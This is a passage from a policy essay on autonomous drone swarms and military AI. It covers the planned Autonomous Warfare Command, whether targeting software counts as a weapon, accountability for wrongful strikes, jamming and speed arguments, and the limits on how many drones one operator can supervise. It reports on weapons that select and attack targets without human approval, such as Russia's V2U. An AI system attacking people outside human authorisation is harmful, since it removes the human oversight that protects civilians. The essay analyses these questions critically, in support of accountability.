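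Many of these decisions may soon belong to a new headquarters. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and its planners want an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Creating the command requires a law, though the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will add its own command beneath it. If one headquarters developed the drones, trained the operators and ran the missions, outsiders would know whom to ask about a mistake, but the people checking the weapon would also work for the people who wanted to use it. The Senate committee's draft would keep some separation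 by having the new command employ its forces through other combatant commands.

### Whether an orchestrator counts as a weapon

Reviewing a weapon at each stage works only if officials agree on what the weapon is. Bondar and Mande argue that the 2026 revision should bring orchestrators under the directive as weapons in their own right. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan argues for a smaller change, which would keep the directive's three classes and explain more precisely how they apply.

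In the 40-drone mission, the orchestrator might run on a laptop, select a launcher and order a drone to attack it. The drone's maker could call the drone semi-autonomous because it attacks only what it is told to attack, and the orchestrator's maker could say that its product carries no explosives and is not a weapon. Under the directive, however, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks targets "selected by an operator", and an operator is a person. If no person selected the launcher, the drone maker's claim fails, and the laptop and the drone together form an autonomous weapon.

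That reading supports Tan, but it depends on officials treating the laptop and the drone as one system. They probably would if the army bought both from one company. But the Pentagon wants orchestrators that can direct drones from many makers, and a unit could connect a new type of drone long after officials had reviewed the first. Bondar and Mande are right that this is a gap. The Pentagon could close it with a sentence stating that software which selects targets for a weapon is part of that weapon system and needs review whenever someone connects it to a substantially different weapon. Tan prefers this kind of clarification, and it would meet most of Bondar and Mande's concern.

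Bondar and Mande's broadest wording would go too far. It would extend the directive to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That might include a program that sends the last crate of batteries to one battalion, because the delivery enables that battalion's attacks. Senior officials could then spend their time reviewing supply software. Bondar and Mande's formal definition is better because it covers only agents that can select and engage targets.

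The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a different extension, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill would require guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force, even when a person makes the final decision. This includes software for planning operations and choosing weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute explains that this is because planning normally involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan.

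| What the software does | The 2023 directive | Bondar and Mande's formal definition | The House committee's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a launcher, which the operator then selects | Semi-autonomous, if the software is part of a weapon system | Not an autonomous weapon | Covered by guidelines |
| Chooses a drone to attack a launcher that the operator selected | Semi-autonomous, if the software is part of a weapon system | Not an autonomous weapon | Covered by guidelines |
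| Selects a launcher and orders a drone to attack it | Autonomous, if officials treat the software and the drone as one system | An autonomous weapon in its own right | Covered by guidelines |
| Sends batteries to one battalion instead of another | Outside | Outside | Probably outside |

The committee's approach makes sense for recommendations, because a person who relies on bad software can approve a bad attack. Guidelines are also a lighter requirement than two rounds of senior approval, so they could reasonably apply to more programs.

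In Tan's own example, a brigade sends a swarm to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Tan asks whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. As with the launchers parked in a field, the operator's choice no longer applies to any tank that the drones lose sight of. If they have to search again, the swarm changes from a semi-autonomous weapon to an autonomous one without anyone changing a setting. Reviewers could require a swarm approved only as semi-autonomous to stop and prompt the operator when it loses track of a target.

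The classes also depend on how a force intends to use a weapon. Tan cites the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, which could reportedly carry out a whole attack alone but in practice waits for an operator's decision. The directive partly addresses this by requiring senior review for weapons that have both kinds of mode. But its exemption depends on whether a weapon is "intended" to work autonomously, and with software, a force could change that intention in an afternoon. Commanders need permission to use a weapon outside its approved class, and a locked setting would make that rule easier to enforce.

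### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose one of the 40 drones mistakes a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher and kills the driver. The engineers had trained the software on too few pictures of lorries. The testers had never tried it on farmland, the senior officials relied on the testers, and the commander relied on the officials. The operator was watching another part of the search area. Everyone made a decision that looked reasonable and can blame someone else. Critics of spreading judgment argue that nobody is really answerable for the driver's death.

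Command responsibility, the legal doctrine that makes superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes, does not settle the matter. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine therefore requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which a drone cannot do because it has no intentions. An operator who made an honest mistake has probably not committed one either.

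Commanders can still be directly liable for their own decisions. Ordering an attack with a weapon they know cannot tell launchers from lorries could be a crime. If the swarm destroyed a lorry at 06:30 and the commander saw the pictures but let the attack continue, a second driver's death would be much harder to excuse. Prosecutors would have to prove the commander's state of mind, though, and the standard varies. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, whereas the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Ordinary carelessness, which is the most likely explanation for the lorry, would usually meet neither standard.

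The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that this is a reason not to use such weapons. Sparrow concluded that it would be unfair or pointless to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon did. The argument is strongest for a machine whose behaviour nobody could have foreseen. In the lorry example, someone could have foreseen the mistake by testing the software on farmland, so the difficulty is mainly that nobody had the specific job of checking, rather than that nobody could be responsible.

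Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the opposite danger, that blame will fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can likewise absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control-room light led the operators to think that a valve had closed, when it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts nevertheless emphasised the operators' errors.

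The operator of 40 drones is in a similar position. An inquiry could note that the operator had a stop button and did not press it, even if the display showed the lorry as a confirmed launcher for only five seconds. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". That leaves out the engineers, testers and contractors. If officials count those people's decisions as part of human judgment when they defend a weapon, they should also count them when it kills the wrong person.

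In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a test of whether a chain of people really controls a weapon. They accept that control need not be direct, but set two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and likely effects and recognises that others may rightly hold him or her responsible.

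The battalion's swarm could fail both the tracking and tracing conditions. If the drones kept attacking after the brigade had crossed the bridge, they would no longer be tracking the commander's reason. The swarm could fail the tracing condition because the engineers may know that the software confuses launchers with loaded lorries but not expect to answer for an attack, while the commander expects to answer for it but may not know about the lorries. Adding more people to the chain would not help, because the condition requires one person to have both kinds of knowledge.

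This makes the tracing condition useful. The engineers could give the commander a short account of how often the software mislabels objects, what terrain it has been tested on, and which objects it is known to confuse. A commander who read that, on farmland, one in ten objects labelled as launchers was really a lorry could refuse the mission, shrink the search area or require approval for each attack. If the engineers withheld the figure, an inquiry would have good reason to hold them responsible instead of the commander.

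Defenders of the view also reply that armed forces already spread responsibility for attacks with ordinary weapons. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had been looking for a different building. U.S. Central Command's investigators blamed a combination of human errors and equipment failures, and concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and Médecins Sans Frontières considered the penalties far too light. No autonomous weapon was involved, so the case shows that the problem is older than swarms, but it hardly shows that long chains of responsibility work well.

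States can also be held responsible for harm when no individual is guilty of a crime. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for violations by its armed forces and, where appropriate, liable to pay compensation. Building on this, *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) proposes that states be held responsible for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if nobody acted wilfully. Compensation would help the driver's family and give governments a financial reason to test weapons properly, but it would not identify who made the mistake or prevent that person from repeating it.

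If human judgment is to be spread over design, authorisation and use, each stage needs a named person with the power to refuse. The directive comes closest to this in its senior review, where identifiable officials must approve a weapon before development and again before use. It is weakest for exempt weapons and for software that a unit connects later, where no equally senior official has to approve the combination. The armed services could ask one officer to sign for each new pairing of orchestrator and drone, and record which test results that officer had seen. After a wrong strike, investigators could then establish whether the officer had ignored a warning, never received it, or faced a fault that the tests had missed.

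## The view that speed and jamming leave no room for a person at the last step

Even after officials have carefully reviewed a weapon, someone or something must decide during the mission whether to attack a particular target. Supporters of the fourth view think that a person will often be unable to make this decision against a capable enemy. The enemy can jam the radio link, send more drones than anyone can assess, or act first by letting its own machines attack without approval. Petraeus and Flanagan write in *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it* that machines in eastern Ukraine already carry out more and more missions at speeds humans cannot match.

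### When the radio link fails

Most drones need a continuous link to an operator. In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande call this the critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. Jamming, hills, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course. If each attack also needs approval over that link, an enemy with a good jammer can stop every attack without shooting down any drones.

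AI-assisted navigation already helps with part of this problem. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an estimate that it raises the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, though their strikes remain imprecise. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for 300 dollars per drone.

But most of this gain does not require software to choose the target. The operator of the Russian Molniya, a cheap attack drone, chooses a target and locks on to it while the link works. The drone then follows the target and continues the attack if the link fails. Its software tracks a moving shape that stands out from the background, without identifying it as a tank or a bus. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one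 version in September 2025.

Both armies also fly drones on fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect. The cable adds weight and reduces range and payload, and 40 drones trailing cables would be hard to manoeuvre as a swarm. Jamming is therefore a strong argument for letting a drone finish an attack that a person has ordered. It supports letting software choose a target only if the target appears after the link is lost.

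### Fifty seconds for ten drones

The argument from speed is clearest in defence. Suppose a base detects an attack drone 1.5 km away, approaching at 30 metres per second. It will arrive in 50 seconds, which is enough time for a person to look at a picture and order a shot. If ten drones arrive together and one person must decide on them in turn, that person has five seconds for each.

| Situation | Time for each decision |
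|---|---|
| One drone, one person | 50 seconds |
| Ten drones, one person | 5 seconds |
| Ten drones, one person, with 10 seconds kept for aiming and firing | 4 seconds |
| Ten drones, five people | 25 seconds |
| Ten drones detected at 6 km, one person | 20 seconds |
| Ten drones, one decision for the whole group | 50 seconds |

A defender can gain time with more people or better sensors, but the attacker can cancel that gain by sending more drones. If one person has 50 seconds to respond to 50 drones, that leaves one second for each. Making a single decision for the whole group allows the full 50 seconds, but the group might include a friendly drone flying home. So there may be too little time for a person to decide on each drone separately, but there is still time to decide whether to open fire at all.

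Speed also matters in attack, because the side that decides sooner can strike first. The size of that advantage depends on what share of the total time the human decision takes. If a drone needs five minutes to find and reach a target, a 30-second approval makes the attack 10 per cent slower. In defending the base, the same 30 seconds would take most of the time available.

If both sides remove people from the last step, their machines will also react to each other. In CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre compares this with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Automated trading at least made the fall worse. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices drop too quickly. Opposing armies have no exchange to halt them, so each would have to build its own way of stopping.

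### Phalanx and Aegis

Navies accepted decades ago that defending a ship can leave no time for a person at the last step. Anti-ship missiles fly at about 300 metres per second or much faster, and a US Navy training text republished by Integrated Publishing puts the time between detecting one and engaging it at less than a minute. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) reports that the US Navy describes such weapons as made for automated responses "that exceed human reaction times". Aegis, the combat system that coordinates radars and missiles on larger American warships, also has an automatic mode.

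In automatic mode, Phalanx ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and opens fire at 3,600 metres, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the 5,500 metres between those points in about 18 seconds. A person assessing six missiles in that time would have about three seconds for each.

People still decide when and where to switch on the automatic mode. On ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a speaker describes an operator switching on the algorithm when too many missiles are coming in. A captain might leave it off near a busy airport and turn it on in a strait where an enemy has been firing missiles. That decision can go wrong. In 1987 two missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a working Phalanx, but the crew had not activated it, according to Military Machine.

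### The Pentagon's Crucible solicitation

Governments now want similar independence in swarms that attack. In March 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) invited companies to show their swarms at a field event called Crucible. CDAO's *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026) required each company to fly at least four drones at once. The office wanted swarms that combine drones from different makers and work where communications are jammed or intermittent. It focused on "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions, including "Find, Fix, Finish", in which "finish" normally means destroying or capturing the target.

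DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* reported that officials' list of desired features included, under human-in-the-loop requirements, "minimal operator intervention required for swarm control". Officials added that the systems would remain under "meaningful human command". An operator who leaves routes and spacing to software could still approve every strike, so minimal intervention does not by itself remove the person from the attack. But neither phrase requires that approval, and a mission that software completes from end to end would seem to include the attack. Taken together, the wording permits a swarm that attacks without approval and favours one.

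Officials also wanted software that could adjust "confidence thresholds and classification types" during a mission. A confidence threshold is the minimum score an object must receive before the software labels it a launcher. If the threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the swarm would also treat less certain matches as launchers, and some of them would be lorries. The officials asked for "dynamic operator control" of the recognition models, so an operator might make such changes while the link works. Without a link, either the threshold stays fixed or the software changes it without the operator.

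The office chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for the event, scheduled for 22–26 June in Florida (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). Other Pentagon offices word their requests differently. In a call for drones that launch from robot boats, the Defense Innovation Unit asked for precision attacks "under operator command" and used "minimal operator intervention" only for recovering the drones. Some requests stay closer to the naval precedent. In September 2026 the US Air Force was looking for AI-controlled swarms to protect its bases (Peck, 2026, *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security*).

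In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth said he wanted AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

### Russia's V2U

The V2U, a Russian attack drone, is the strongest evidence that an army has already removed the person from the last step. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described its key feature as the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets", according to Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). The drone carries a warhead of up to 3 kg, has a range of about 40 to 60 km, and navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. An operator could also fly the early version by hand over a mobile-phone connection, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications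 of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. Russia has reportedly used V2Us in groups of two to about six (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025).

The CSIS study of Russian drones reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems, while those recovered in October and November had no means of outside communication. This is good evidence that nobody could call off an attack by the later version. The evidence that it chose its own targets comes from its recognition software, which can detect vehicles and people, and from reports of how it behaves. The lack of a modem does not prove this, because a drone without one could also fly to coordinates entered before launch.

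In one reported attack in May 2025, seven V2Us detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as autonomous behaviour, but drones recovered a month or two later still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group. CSIS also suggests that V2Us recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

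In a single CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", with Russia the closest, and later that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The statements conflict unless they refer to different standards. By their definition, a genuinely autonomous drone is given only a goal and then plans its route, navigates, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. If the reports are right, the later V2U falls short of that standard but meets the looser American definition of an autonomous weapon system.

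The V2U also appears to be an exception. Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that the vast majority of unmanned systems in the war were far from autonomous. If jamming left no room for a person, armies would have stopped using pilots on the heavily jammed front in Ukraine. So far they have mostly responded to jamming with cables, better navigation and drones that finish an attack a pilot has begun.

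### From incoming missiles to parked lorries

Phalanx's targets are fairly easy to recognise. Anti-ship missiles come in few kinds, and hardly anything civilian flies low and straight at a warship at 300 metres per second. Mistakes still happen, as when American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but a missile's shape, speed and direction make it much easier to identify than a vehicle parked in a farmyard.

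Software on a small drone has to tell a launcher from a lorry, and a working launcher from one already destroyed. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys, smoke and heat-masking covers. According to Steckler, the best recognition models that fit on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. A mistake by the swarm may kill a farmer, whereas a mistake by Phalanx may waste ammunition or, rarely, hit a friendly aircraft.

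The naval gun's crew is also close enough to switch it off even if the enemy jams the radio, whereas nobody can switch off a drone that attacks alone because it has lost its link. Being able to stop a weapon matters most when a fault repeats. Scharre argues in the CNAS report that people prevented many more Patriot errors by halting the batteries. ARI similarly argues that current AI models are most fragile in the conditions that make autonomy attractive, when nobody can step in.

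An attacker also seldom faces the defender's deadline. The base has only 50 seconds because the enemy chose when to attack, whereas the battalion usually decides when its own swarm strikes. If its drones find ten launchers, they can track the launchers while the operator approves the attacks one at a time. At 30 seconds each, this takes five minutes, and the ten drones can then strike together. The delay uses battery power and gives the enemy time to notice the drones, but the operator can still approve each attack.

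Some attacks do have a deadline. A launcher that has stopped and raised its tubes may fire within a minute, and a drone under fire may be shot down before it can circle again. If the drone's link is also down, nobody can approve the strike in time.

### What supporters reply

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that home in on targets without human guidance, and not only in defence. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* cites AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, and Javelin, an anti-tank missile that needs no guidance after launch. The speaker on ChinaTalk describes a missile that a pilot fires at an enemy radar. After flying some distance, it switches on its own sensor, finds a radar and destroys it, even if that radar is on the roof of a school.

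These examples show that a person does not always supervise an attack to the end. They are weaker support for letting a swarm hunt for hours unsupervised, because the pilot has a particular target in mind and the missile arrives soon after launch.

The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* answers the objection about civilians by proposing that the rules for autonomous weapons depend on where they are used. Air defence units already work under three settings. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order, under "weapons tight" only at targets positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at any target not positively identified as friendly. The article would let autonomous weapons attack warships in the Taiwan Strait under one of the looser settings, but would require a person to authorise each attack in central Tehran.

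This reply is sensible, but anyone who makes it gives up the general claim that speed leaves no room for a person. The approach still depends on the recognition software, as any limit on target types does. The battalion's search area contains both empty valleys and farms, so its commander would need different settings for different parts of the map.

Bondar and Mande add that waiting has a downside, because Russia learns from every engagement. They propose that American forces experiment in exercises, which would let them gain experience without giving up human approval in combat.

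The hardest reply to answer is that when the link is down, the only alternative to an attack by software is no attack. How often this matters depends on how the enemy uses jamming. Suppose the swarm finds 12 launchers in four hours, a third of them about to fire, and jamming blocks the link a quarter of the time. If the timing of the jamming is unrelated to the launches, only one launcher (12 × ⅓ × ¼) would be both about to fire and out of the operator's reach. An enemy who jams the link whenever its launchers prepare to fire would raise that number to four.

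The sample order for the battalion forbids attacks by drones that have lost contact, so all four launchers could fire at the bridge. The commander could add an exception for a launcher with raised tubes in the empty part of the valley, if tests had shown that the software could recognise one there. The ban would remain near the farms, and the brigade would have to accept the risk of rockets or cross the river elsewhere.

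## How many drones one person can supervise

Even when the radio link works, an operator can think about only one problem at a time. If a person must approve every attack, the operator has to give each one enough attention. If setting limits on the drones is enough, the operator needs much less attention, though most armed forces would still want someone watching. Researchers have measured how many machines one person can handle, so this is the first dispute between the four views that experiments can help settle.

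### Neglect time and interaction time

Researchers call the number of machines one person can supervise fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, argued that it rises when robots tolerate neglect for longer and take up less of a person's time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, defined both quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. The formula is:

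fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other robots a person can attend to while neglecting one, and adding 1 includes the neglected robot in the total.

Suppose each of the battalion's drones can search for 480 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's time, perhaps to be given a new area to search. Dividing 480 by 20 and adding one gives a fan-out of 25. Each drone takes 20 seconds out of every 500, or 4 per cent of the operator's time, so 25 drones would leave the operator no pause. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Staying within that limit, the operator could supervise 17 drones.

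Supervising all 40 drones would take 160 per cent of one person's time. To reduce this to 70 per cent, engineers would have to lengthen the neglect time from 8 minutes to about 19, or cut each intervention from 20 seconds to about 8.5.

These times depend on the surroundings as well as the drone. Crandall and colleagues point out that a robot can be neglected for less time in a cluttered place, so the same drone would have a lower fan-out over farmland than over an empty valley. The times also depend on what level of performance is chosen as acceptable. A commander who doesn't mind drones circling idly for a few minutes can give each operator more of them. A company's claim that one person can supervise 50 drones therefore means little unless the company also states how well the drones must perform.

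### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and that no drone has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If a drone waits 20 seconds on average before the operator turns to it, the fan-out drops from 25 to 13.

Some of the waiting comes from queues. If four drones need help at the same moment and each takes the operator 20 seconds, the last one waits a minute. This can happen even when the operator's average load is quite low.

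Switching between drones also takes time. An operator who has been studying a valley needs a moment to work out where the next drone is and which way its camera points. Crandall and colleagues note that the robot's performance may keep falling while the operator does this. A few demanding drones can also disrupt the schedule. If one is watching a suspected launcher and needs checking every minute, the operator can fit in only three other interventions before going back to it.

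The longest waits occur when the operator does not realise that a drone needs help. These lapses can last from seconds to minutes and can result from boredom as well as overwork. In Cummings and Mitchell's study, this loss of awareness was the main source of delay. Including all the waits reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 per cent. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator dealt only with exceptions, the number fell by 36 per cent. If the same reductions applied to the battalion's drones, the ceiling of 25 would fall to 8 or 16.

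The 36 per cent matters for any plan to put the operator on the loop. Drones in such a system don't wait for permission, so queues should nearly disappear, but an operator can still fail to notice that something has gone wrong.

Cummings and Mitchell based their study on a simulation in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones took off with their routes and targets already assigned, and the operator dealt with surprises and armed and fired the weapons. The display marked every target and allowed the operator to fire only when the simulated rules of engagement permitted it. The operators therefore had to act at the right time but did not have to decide whether a target was genuine.

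The formula also favours swarms too little because it treats each robot as independent, with none able to do another's job. In a swarm, one drone can replace another, and an operator can give a single order to a whole group. If the operator directs ten groups of four, and each group needs 20 seconds of attention after every 480, the load falls from 160 per cent to 40. A group would probably need more attention than a single drone, but even at 35 seconds per group the load would be just under 70 per cent.

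### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The best evidence that directing robots in groups works comes from the final exercise of OFFSET, DARPA's programme for swarms in cities, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) belonged to one of the programme's two main teams and studied that team's operators at the exercise. Their paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, concludes that one person can.

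Two people usually took turns as operator. They wore virtual-reality headsets and could not see the robots from the room where they worked. The operator loaded a plan the team had prepared before the mission, started its phases and then added orders, such as surveying a particular building. The software could choose suitable robots nearby, and each robot found its own route. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the operator to a quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

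Sensors recorded the operators' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. An algorithm turned these readings into a workload score every five seconds. Over 12 shifts it produced 12,181 usable scores, of which 377, or about 3 per cent, counted as overload.

Some periods were harder than average. On 16 November the team kept as many robots moving as it could to impress visitors. The operator sent out 74 different vehicles in 35 minutes and was overloaded for 16 per cent of that time. After the visitors left, overload fell to about 5 per cent of the time, even though the team added 30 simulated vehicles and the operator deployed 103 in all. The number of robots was therefore not the main cause of overload.

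The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a day when the radio network kept failing and the operator was struggling to give orders to a small group of simulated vehicles. Both operators also said that choosing robots by hand added to their workload. On one shift, an operator had to pick simulated aircraft from a list that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people standing near the real ones. One operator said that whenever they could not rely on the software to choose robots, they were "stuck in the mud" and could not think about anything else. In terms of the formula, choosing by hand turns one intervention with a group into many interventions with single robots.

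The Senate committee's draft would require, as a safeguard, that operators be able to take manual control of an autonomous weapon. One person can do that with one drone, but not with 40 that go wrong at the same time. For a swarm, a command that makes every drone stop attacking would be more useful.

The 3 per cent is a rough figure. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from averages in a model of one person supervising one aircraft. This is a serious gap because one of the operators attributed 35 per cent of their workload to vision. Both operators had also helped to develop the system and had been on the project for four years. The operator had help from a colleague, who said which orders to give, and from others who changed batteries and watched for accidents. The study measured the operators' workload but did not count their mistakes.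 It is still good evidence that an expert can direct about a hundred vehicles when software chooses and steers them.

Adding a second operator had mixed results. On the last shift, two operators worked together, each covering half of the team's area, and deployed 110 vehicles. The one who wore the sensors was never overloaded and found the work easier. The other felt busier, partly from having to explain their actions and work out which operator had caused something near the boundary between their areas.

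### Speech and gestures

A better interface can raise fan-out by shortening each intervention. If the battalion's operator needed 10 seconds per drone instead of 20, the maximum would rise from 25 drones to 49.

Williamson, Taranta and colleagues (2023), in *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces*, tried this with the other OFFSET team. One operator sat in a tower and drew symbols on a digital map, each standing for an order such as scanning a building. The operator could limit an order to certain robots by drawing a loop around them. Another operator walked around the town wearing a headset that laid computer graphics over the real view, and could select a building by pinching the air in front of it and then say what the robots should do there. The team normally ran 60 robots and launched close to 100 in a stress test. Williamson and colleagues report that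 the operator in the tower kept effective command of them, but they relied on observation and users' comments and did not measure workload.

The software nearly always recognised the gestures of the operator who had trained it. With visitors, it often chose the wrong command or recognised nothing. People who talk with their hands could set off a command by accident. One user complained, "I drew at the wrong location. Now there's a tactic at my feet." Many visitors asked for buttons instead.

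Williamson and colleagues expect that training the software for each operator would solve the recognition problem. It probably would, but a tired operator could still draw in the wrong place. That mistake wastes a few minutes in a search but could kill someone in an attack, so an attack order needs a check before the drones act on it. If confirming the target on a map takes 10 seconds, an intervention that speech had cut from 20 seconds to 10 would take 20 again. The spoken orders that the Pentagon wants may therefore save a lot of time in moving drones but much less in attacking.

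### Swarms that change size

The number of drones an operator has to watch changes as some land for batteries and others get shot down. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how people cope with this. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones flying across a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental workload.

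Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. But participants tended to report a higher workload after a small reduction than when the number had stayed the same, as if the earlier effort had not worn off. Adding eight or more drones at once lowered accuracy, and some participants said sudden increases made them panic.

This suggests that the battalion's orchestrator should bring drones back from a battery change a few at a time. The experiment supports only modest conclusions, because the participants were not trained operators and the clips were very short. Hunt and colleagues also acknowledge that software can do most of this monitoring, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

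### Crews in Ukraine

The number of drones per person is much lower in the war in Ukraine. According to CSIS, the three to six people behind one small drone's strike include a commander, a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, and an engineer who prepares the explosives.

Swarmer reportedly reduces the crew from nine people to three. A unit flying the usual three drones would then need one person per drone instead of three. With eight drones, each person would handle nearly three drones. That is a large saving for an army short of soldiers, but it is far from 100 robots per person. The full crew may also be larger than three, because the company's founder, who gave Defense One the figure, listed neither an engineer nor a commander.

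Much of the gap comes from who gets counted. The Fort Campbell figure covers only the person in the headset, while the Ukrainian figures include people who plan the mission or prepare the drone. If Adams and colleagues had counted everyone who changed batteries, watched for accidents or passed on instructions, their ratio of drones to people would have been much lower. Ukrainian crews also face an enemy who jams their radios and shoots at them. At Fort Campbell, the network failed for much of one shift even without jamming.

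The comparison also shows that software first replaces much of the steering, but someone still has to arm the drones, replace their batteries and decide what to attack. A battalion that assigns one operator to 40 drones would need other soldiers for those jobs.

### Steering drones and judging targets

Most of the high numbers come from tests of how well people direct movement. At Fort Campbell, the organisers put machine-readable tags, similar to QR codes, on buildings and boxes. When a robot's camera read a tag, the software looked up whether it stood for a civilian, an enemy or something else, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a launcher.

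Adams and colleagues expect that recognition errors or live video would add to the operator's workload. Earlier OFFSET exercises tried live video, but it was of little use outdoors because image quality was poor, bandwidth was limited and robots kept losing contact.

In one run described by Williamson and colleagues, the robots reported more than 600 finds in the first 20 minutes, or about one every two seconds. Without the tags, a person who needed 30 seconds to judge each find would have needed five hours to judge them all. Even if only a tenth had needed a person's judgment, the work would have taken 30 minutes, which is longer than the robots took to report all the finds.

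The same calculation is possible for the battalion's four-hour mission. Suppose the operator directs ten groups of drones, which takes 40 per cent of the time, and needs 30 seconds to judge each possible launcher:

| Possible launchers to judge | Time spent judging | Load from judging | Total load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 minutes | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| 144 | 72 minutes | 30% | 70% |
| 240 | 2 hours | 50% | 90% |

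Once an operator directs groups of drones, the workload depends more on the number of sightings than on the number of drones. An operator can easily judge twelve launchers in four hours. But if the software also flags 19 lorries, barns and decoys for every launcher, the operator has 240 objects to judge in the same four hours, which is too little time. Raising the software's confidence threshold would reduce the false alarms but also hide some of the real launchers from the operator.

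Based on these numbers, one operator could probably approve every attack by a 40-drone swarm when sightings are rare and spread out. But if four possible launchers appear together, the operator reaches the last one after 90 seconds, and a launcher with its tubes raised may fire within a minute. The software could put the most urgent sighting first, though it would then influence which attacks a person considers in time.

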